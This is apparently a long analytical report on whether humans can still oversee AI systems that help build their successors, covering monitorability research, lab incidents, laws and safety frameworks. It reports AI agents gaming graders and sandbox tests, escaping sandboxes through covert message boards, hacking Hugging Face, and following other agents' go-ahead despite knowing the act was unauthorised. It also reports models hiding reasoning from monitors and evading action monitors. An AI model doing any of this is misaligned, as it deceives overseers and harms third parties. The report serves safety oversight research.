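Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. The company has to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate the text it grades from the text it doesn't. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing any reasoning.

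The last change may be the hardest to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing when their base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token))

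where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining works by making this number smaller. The same process that makes models more capable therefore also lets them do more without writing anything down. If AI researchers find better pretraining methods, as labs hope they will, the next models will probably be harder to follow as a by-product, even if nobody intends it.

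Some changes to a model's architecture, the basic design of the network, have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and monitorability, and asks every frontier lab to publish how the two are related in its own models. This request is reasonable because the results would show how quickly monitorability is getting worse without revealing how a lab trains its models.

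UK AISI has measured how well AI models reason without writing out their working. It gave them mathematics problems to solve this way, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times describe the difficulty of the problems, and nobody knows how well they carry over to other kinds of thinking.

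The figures still matter because the argument that reasoning reveals intent works for plans too hard to make without writing. If a model can handle only 6-minute problems without writing, anything more elaborate should leave a trace in its written reasoning. When the limit rises to 40 minutes, many more plans could fall below it, including most of the ways an agent might cut corners on an ordinary task. Reading the reasoning can still expose a long and complicated scheme, but finding none is less reliable evidence that there was no simple one.

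Models' control over what they do write has also changed, although the evidence is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that frontier models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning. Larger models did somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more post-training (the training that comes after pretraining) and with longer thinking. This was reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. By November, the company had found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase this control. Both results may be right if different kinds of post-training have different effects. The finding about model-generated data is a particular concern for successors, because developers already routinely train models on text written by older ones.

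UK AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that read only their actions. So if a model's reasoning becomes uninformative, a lab can't simply rely on monitoring its actions instead.

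UK AISI had warned in May 2026 that these things might happen. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the institute's December findings, says that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The institute still considers monitoring useful but has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

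It might be possible to reverse it deliberately. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. They use a standard quantity called mutual information. If R is the reasoning and A is the answer, it is

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

Here H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the reasoning, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose a model gives safe and unsafe answers equally often, so H(A) is one bit. If the reasoning lets a reader predict the answer with 90 percent confidence, H(A | R) is about 0.47 bits, and the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits of information. Reasoning unrelated to the answer would supply no information about it.

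The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to deceive. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways, and all three became easier to monitor. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

This result is encouraging and counts against the idea that the decline is inevitable. But a reader who can predict what a model will do doesn't necessarily know why. A model could write that it will delete a file, give a false motive, and still score well. The method also trains the reasoning directly, which labs have been trying to avoid, and it would need much more testing before a lab could safely use it on a frontier model. It may also do less for a model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning to solve the problem.

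*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes models as possibly getting safer while also getting harder to monitor, and Astra fits that description. It misbehaved less than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests, but its system card reports that its reasoning contains less incriminating information when it does misbehave. The second change weakens the evidence for the first, since a monitor could find fewer problems in a new model's reasoning either because the model misbehaves less or because it writes down less about its misbehavior.

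### A hundred agents and an unread complaint box

Even if every agent wrote out its reasoning honestly, people would still have to read it in time. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2026, describes how little time they may have.

The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some problems were easy and others were unsolved conjectures. The agents could send each other private messages, post on a public board and read a shared library of accepted proofs. The researchers told them that their proofs must be genuine and that any attempt to bypass the checks would earn no credit. The agents also had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances to the organisers.

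Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that the run began at 11:18 and that the agents had correctly solved 37 problems by 12:15. One agent then found a flaw that made the automatic grader accept worthless proofs, and the trick spread through the shared library. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Fourteen agents cheated. Nine used the trick right away, and five hesitated first. Some concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff, because they saw the grader accepting false proofs. Others saw that honest work had become pointless, because a problem left the pool as soon as the grader accepted any proof of it. An agent could spend a long time on a real proof and lose the problem to a fake one.

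Another 24 agents objected. They warned others, filed bug reports and suggested fixes, and one recorded in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until integrity was restored. Another wrote on the public board, "This conference is a sham!" Nobody was reading the complaints during the run, and the researchers analysed them only afterwards. The objectors could not remove a false proof or stop another agent. The other 62 agents never found out about the trick, and found no problems left when they finished their own work.

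This was a single run in a simulation, with a weak grader and no one trying to supervise it, so it doesn't prove that people couldn't have stopped the cheating. If someone on duty had been alerted to the first complaint, they might have paused the run and saved most of the problems. The researchers see the objections as a promising sign, and Clark adds that shared message channels give people a place to look for trouble.

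However, the person on duty would have had to notice the complaint, work out that it was justified and find a way to stop the agents, all in less than half an hour. That would be hard even for a company that takes monitoring seriously. OpenAI said that its monitoring of internal coding agents sent severe cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. If a review of the DeepMind run had started after the full 30 minutes, it would have begun three minutes after the last problem had gone. If the run had been part of reinforcement learning, the false proofs would have earned high scores, and training would have made the model more likely to produce them.

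Clark also reports a less clear-cut case from outside a simulation. In June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki to share answers and techniques during a web-search task in which they were supposed only to read the internet. Outside researchers later found 18,000 of their posts. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because the company intervened. That is a quick response by ordinary standards, but in a day the DeepMind agents could have used up their problems about fifty times.

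### Who checks the monitor?

Labs handle both the volume and the speed mainly by using AI systems as monitors. UK AISI describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR had tested the company's monitoring of its internal agents over three weeks that summer and found several gaps, including that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began.

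Anthropic has a similar need for automated monitoring. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) cites the company as saying that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on its most-used internal platform in August. Automated monitors checked the agents' actions before they were carried out, and people supervised the work. AI monitors can check every action of 30,000 agents, which no person could do. If they can also block an action, it doesn't matter that a human reviewer would arrive half an hour later.

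How much people still see then depends on what the monitor passes on to them. A calculation with invented numbers shows why reviewing its alerts could be difficult. Suppose 30,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, and one action in a million is seriously harmful. That makes 30 million actions a day, 30 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 80 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000 would produce 24 real alerts and about 3,000 false ones. At five minutes each, reading them all would take about 250 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 30 people. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be real, so the reviewers could also easily become careless.

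The lab could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would then miss more harmful actions. The lab could instead have a second AI system sort the alerts. This may well be the sensible choice, but people would then see only the actions that the monitor flagged and the second system passed on.

An AI monitor also depends on some of the same evidence that is getting worse. It can read all of a model's written reasoning, but not a plan the model never wrote down. If it comes from the same family as the model it monitors, it may share that model's blind spots, as AI judges can in evaluations. Adding older models as monitors would bring some variety, but they may be too weak to understand what the newest model is doing. A lab can also plant examples of misconduct and count how many the monitor catches, but this tests only the kinds of misconduct someone thought to plant.

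AI monitors restore coverage and speed that people could not provide by themselves, but whether they restore human oversight depends on how easily people can check their reports. The findings of OpenAI's scan for graded reasoning were easy to check, because an engineer could look at what a grader had been sent and see whether it included text the grader wasn't supposed to receive. It is much harder to decide whether an agent's odd choice of experiment was a mistake, a shortcut or an attempt to influence the next model. To overrule a monitor on that question, a person would have to understand the research about as well as the agent did, and people who have handed over most of the research get less and less practice at it.

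## Do checks before public release cover what a model does inside the lab?

A lab that can't review everything its models do can still limit harm through staged release, which controls who can use a new model and how soon by widening access step by step. OpenAI calls its version iterative deployment, which Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety* (2025) describes as releasing a system, learning from how people use it and improving the safety measures in response. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator, releasing it in four steps over nine months, starting with the smallest version.

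The main argument for staging is that a rare fault does less harm while few people are using the model. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and the lab needs to see three cases to recognise the pattern. If the first group gives the model 1,000 tasks a day, the lab will see three cases in about a month. If the lab opens the model to everyone at 10 million tasks a day, the fault will occur about 1,000 times on the first day. Staging only helps if someone studies the cases between steps, and if the first three do not cause a disaster.

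The steps can also differ in what users are allowed to do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to make Astra widely available but allow advanced cybersecurity work only for a small group of testers at first, and then for more people through a programme for defenders. Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, although the model also powers a security product for all its enterprise customers.

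### What happens before release

A model that helps build its successor does much of that work before its own public release. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks. They also used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its training, so internal use can begin before there is a finished model to test.

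Those early versions may behave worse than the one the public gets. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions. A system card that accurately describes the released model can therefore be a poor guide to the versions that were writing the company's code a month earlier. If the lab decides not to release the model, the public is safer, but the lab still has the code, training data and experimental results the model produced.

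An unreleased model can also affect work outside the company. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox to post a faster way of training a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen it, and the company lists six later record-setting entries that cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one of those entries while an outside company was testing Claude. The improvement was harmless, but it reached another developer's model before the model that found it was available to the public.

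In this case, OpenAI had used staged release inside the company, and it paused access when problems appeared. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who took it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular system even though this slowed its own research. Mowshowitz replied, "The bad news is that OpenAI doing this was good news." Both points are reasonable. The episode is decent evidence that staged release can work for staff use, but it doesn't cover models still in training or under evaluation. OpenAI published its account on July 20, 2026, the same day its security staff found evidence that such models had broken into another company.

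### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. An incident followed involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to a research model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public that month, also took part.

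The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But since May, agents in several training runs had been leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but agents in the ExploitGym runs soon set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

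Between July 11 and 13, agents ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They were trying to pass a test. Many had already found the right answer by cheating, but they expected the grader to check how they had found it, so they looked for a way to fool that check in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

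When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Meanwhile, agents were working their way back into OpenAI's network, and on July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to discover this second intrusion. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on July 20 and announced its involvement on July 21.

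### What the models had learned

One cause was training that rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, so training made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task.

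The evaluation then gave the agents a strong reason to use what they had learned. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. This group made up 22 percent of the tasks in the evaluation but 93 percent of those discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up than a solved one:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47 times

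Agents rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had trained its models to persist because that helps with hard problems, but the agents had not learned well enough when to stop and report that a task could not be done.

The agents had also learned to cooperate. OpenAI trains some models to share work through an approved tool, and it believes this gave the agents the idea of sharing work without one. In rare cases during training, they had improvised their own channels, and training had rewarded them for it. They also accepted instructions from one another too readily. One agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but it carried on after another agent posted "GO".

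Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and left, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Many of them did so even though they recognised that what they were doing was wrong or outside their task.

All of these causes arose in training or testing. A review before release might have found them in a model OpenAI planned to sell, but nobody had scheduled one for a research model that would stay inside the company, even though such a model can shape later ones. OpenAI stopped work on the research model and its derivatives, and now says it will run alignment evaluations on models it uses only internally or as teachers for other models.

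### Protections that only customers had

Customers use OpenAI's models through software that adds standing instructions, blocks some requests and has a second model review risky actions. The evaluation environment had none of these protections. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A model that is acceptably safe as a product may therefore be much less safe inside the company.

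Labs switch off some protections to see a model's full abilities, so they run their most dangerous tests with fewer safeguards than any customer has and depend heavily on the sandbox.

The same reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can watch a test without changing the result. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but the test favours the monitors, since OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make them better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

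Meanwhile, the safeguards on released models hindered the defence. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to fight the intrusion with Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work on safety grounds, so the company switched to a Chinese open-source model.

### The warnings people had

A day's notice would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's technical report shows that people had several earlier chances to act.

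| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board | On-call staff advised that they did not have to stop the run |
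| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of the service's credentials | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |

People would have had less than half an hour to react in the Google DeepMind simulation, but OpenAI's staff had two weeks between the June 27 alert and the first intrusion into Hugging Face. The responders traced the activity correctly but misjudged how serious it was, and what they knew did not reach the people who made the decisions in July. OpenAI needed a rule about who had to be told of such an event and what they had to do, because faster staff would not have solved this.

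Outsiders will find it hard to learn more about this part of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. They spent six days on its premises and received more than a thousand transcripts, and they say they noted anything important to their conclusions that the company removed. But their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. There is therefore good independent evidence of what the agents did, but almost none of why people let them continue. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals, and says it is still reviewing why it did not.

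### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began disconnecting its research systems from the internet on July 20. Besides the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it put its largest planned run on hold. Smaller runs and tests continued under tighter controls.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. Simple detectors read the model's internal activity at each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. This adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work, which may help explain why a lab might not have done it everywhere before.

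OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The rule's main benefit is that it changes what happens when people are unsure. In June, the responders let a run continue because nothing convinced them that they had to stop it. Under the new rule, they could have let it continue only if they were convinced that the alert was false, and they already knew it was genuine. But the monitor would still have had to classify the alert as severe. A delay of up to an hour is also too long for some things agents can do, and OpenAI is working on systems that would end an evaluation if nobody responded. Its eventual goal is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.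 That would deal with the shortage of human time, but how well it worked would depend on how accurately the monitor classified problems.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, two days after it published its account of the incident. By then it had introduced new safety and security requirements, which it had written itself. It was still holding back some smaller experiments.

### Where the computing power went

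OpenAI's July shutdown of the service behind its training environments sharply reduced all of its reinforcement learning, but its August restriction on Astra applied to only one class of model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and that the company was pausing any work on it that did not meet stricter security rules.

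In the following week, a 17.2 percent increase in the hardware used for reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85 percent of the 59.2 percent drop for Astra-class models, according to OpenAI. The company gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out the proportions. If A is what Astra-class models had before the restriction and O is what the other models had, then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so O ≈ 2.9 × A

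Astra-class models had therefore been using about a quarter of the hardware in these workloads, and the total fell by only about 2 percent.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls this a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That is slightly unfair, because the restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model in secure surroundings, and it can do that even if other research speeds up. But the finding matters for successor models, because researchers who can't use one model can develop training methods on another and apply them to the next generation. A lab that wants to slow the work itself would have to limit total computing power or shut down something all the models need.

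This evidence covers one week at one company, and OpenAI describes the pattern as consistent with substitution but does not claim to have proved it. Some of the increase might have happened anyway. Still, staff also reported finding other uses for the hardware, and a lab is unlikely to leave expensive chips idle.

### Could people still stop it?

The incident was a failure of safeguards. The sandbox failed, monitoring did not cover the evaluations, and OpenAI learned that it had attacked another company only after the victim disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that labs could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test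 environments.

But people did eventually stop the models, despite the losses and delays this caused. OpenAI shut down a research model it had presumably spent a great deal on, moved staff to security work and delayed its largest run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in mid-August that parts of the company's training were still on hold. This is evidence against the view that commercial pressure makes any pause impossible.

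Stopping took time, however. OpenAI believed by July 23 that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. It stopped all remaining training and use of the main research model on July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version. With tens of thousands of agents running, people need good records to find everything they have decided to turn off.

The stronger reason for doubt is that an outage, a compromised cluster and a break-in at another company prompted the pause, and those are hard to ignore. If an older model passes a subtle fault to its successor, there may be no outage and no victim to complain. The incident shows that people at OpenAI could stop training after serious, visible damage. Stopping it because of an odd pattern in the logs is much harder, and in May and June, when they had only odd patterns to go on, they let the work continue.

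These models were being trained and tested, and their goal was to pass a test. None was in charge of training a successor, so the incident is not an example of an AI system taking control of its own development, but some of what they did bears on that possibility. One agent replaced a trusted component of the evaluation system with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any test then used it. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says Astra played no part, but this second model came from the same family as Astra. So one model's misconduct helped another misbehave without passing through any training data.

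In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That may be too pessimistic, but a similar pause could be harder to carry out once AI does more of the research. After the attack, OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its systems. A lab whose security work depends on the models it needs to shut down may have to choose between stopping them and repairing the damage.

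### Reviews before internal use

Labs have started to run some checks earlier. Anthropic's 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview was a real change, because staff might otherwise have started using the model while the tests were still running. But a one-day review can catch only faults that show up quickly. OpenAI's agents left their first message in May and attacked Hugging Face two months later.

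The public also tends to hear about internal use late. The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that outside partners had Mythos Preview well before Anthropic published the model's system card on April 7, and that the company's own policy required it to discuss the risks sooner.

A safety case is a detailed argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risks are low enough. Google DeepMind already reviewed safety cases before publicly launching models that had reached certain dangerous capability levels. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine learning research. The internal reviews address the problem of successor models more directly than a release check does, because they cover the relevant ability and happen before the company relies on the model.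 *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that the company's policy, updated in April 2026, still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside.

Both companies review a model before it goes into wide use. OpenAI's research model was not in wide use, so it might not have triggered either review. To cover such a case, a lab would need checks that begin during training and apply to every model that can use tools. OpenAI has now adopted roughly this approach for its most capable models.

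### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use most directly. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any such assessment, normally every three months. The law doesn't require a model to pass a test before staff can use it, and it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

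The Hugging Face incident shows how much can happen below that threshold. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got around controls, and some tried to deceive an automated grader, so it is debatable whether the law required a report.

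New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its amended text largely follows California's law, so it should cover internal use in much the same way, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act applies to models used inside the lab. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, and it defines that phrase to include a company's own use. But it exempts systems that serve only scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A lab could argue that a model working on its successor falls under both exemptions. But the same model often writes code for products and does other office work, so research may not be its only purpose. The Act's preamble also suggests that the rules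 for general-purpose models don't apply to purely internal processes, unless these are essential to providing a product or service to others, as building the next commercial model seems to be.

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so developers that sign the code have to consider that ability when they assess a model covered by the Act. OpenAI never meant to sell the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a court or regulator would first have to decide whether the Act covers a model like that.

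## What have the labs promised to do when AI research becomes automated?

The laws on internal use require companies to publish a framework and report on the risks, but they leave most of the substance to the companies, which write the frameworks themselves. What happens when AI systems take over the research therefore depends largely on what each company has promised and whether it would keep that promise when doing so became expensive.

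### If this, then that

A safety framework consists mainly of promises that if a model reaches a certain capability threshold, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and the company takes on the burden of the safeguards only if the ability appears.

The design works best when a company can test for an ability in advance and controls a step that must happen before the ability can cause harm. Help with biological weapons comes fairly close to meeting both conditions. A lab can compare a model's answers with those of virologists, and it can add classifiers before anyone outside the lab uses the model.

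Automated research fits the design less well. Its most direct sign is faster research at the company, which shows up only after the models have been at work for some time. The work also happens inside the company, so holding back a release would not stop it.

| Company | Threshold | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its researchers and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Logging and AI review of all critical development work, alignment assessments, security projects, a risk report with outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
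| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet the company's High standard | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |
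| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use | Internal governance bodies |

Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, and OpenAI is rewriting its own. All three companies treat a large speedup in research as a danger in itself, because new risks could appear faster than people can deal with them. They differ a good deal on how they would respond.

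### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has changed its definition of automated research several times. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, models cross the threshold if they could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. They also cross it if overall AI capabilities improve at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration is likely.

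Doubling the rate of progress is harder than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective" computing power grows by a factor of

3 × 3 = 9

Twice that rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to become 81 / 3 = 27 times as efficient, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic improvement in one. Researchers could easily become twice as productive without coming near the threshold, and Anthropic says explicitly that the threshold does not mean doubled productivity.

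If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with Claude's constitution. It would also test its auditing methods by attacking them, and publish the results in a risk report reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. These are sensible measures for a lab whose models work on their successors, but AI systems would do much of the checking.

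Anthropic also recommends much more demanding steps for every frontier developer at this point. A developer should make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, deliberately or by accident. It should also show that even malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic adds that AI systems may by then produce much of the research behind the risk assessment, so developers should carefully consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. This concern is justified, but it is part of the recommendations that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

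In July Anthropic clarified the threshold that matters for successor models. If AI systems did most of the research but progress was no faster than before because ideas had become so hard to find, Anthropic would not count this as dramatic acceleration, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect a runaway process. But people would be as far removed from the training of the next model as they would be if progress had accelerated, and the checks that depend on them would be just as weak. A lab could therefore lose sight of what its models are doing without crossing the threshold, which measures the speed of progress.

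A separate threshold partly covers this gap. It applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible consequences. Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies, because they could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge them. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will describe the risk and the company's monitoring. It expects to make a strong case that sabotage is unlikely, but does not guarantee that it can.

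### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) pledged not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The pledge had no exception for the behaviour of rivals.

The 2025 policy also had a lower threshold for research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

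Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Its main reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite was meant to make its decisions more transparent.

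Anthropic now relies heavily on two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security, alignment and other safeguards. Anthropic describes these as public goals instead of hard commitments, but promises to grade its progress towards them openly. A risk report, due every three to six months, describes what the models can do, how the company protects against harm, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly.

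This gives outsiders more to read than before, but they no longer have a rule that sets out in advance when Anthropic must stop. The company still says it would strongly consider a pause to make its models safer, and it paused some training in 2026. But under the current policy, it can judge a risk to be high, explain publicly why it is going ahead, and still keep its promises.

### What happened when METR checked a risk report

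In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of the case rested on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

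A miscounted answer matters more in a small survey. If all 20 respondents say the model could not replace a junior colleague, up to about 14 percent of the whole staff could still disagree, at 95 percent confidence. Even a perfect count would show only what people believed about the model, and people at the same company may share a wrong impression.

METR's more important objection was to the report's reasoning, which focused on full automation and missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all the work. A lab could then face the dangers of very fast progress while correctly reporting that its models could not replace its researchers.

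METR accepted the low risk estimate because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released, largely from three months of use. This evidence included METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed with the estimate if it had only had the original report.

Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review of the version it expected the company to publish. METR still recommended reading its first review, of the original report, first. On the whole this is a good result for outside review, because METR had access to private material, criticised the company in public and got a response. But METR had no power to delay anything, and a model somewhat more capable than Opus 4.6 might have been dangerous during those three months.

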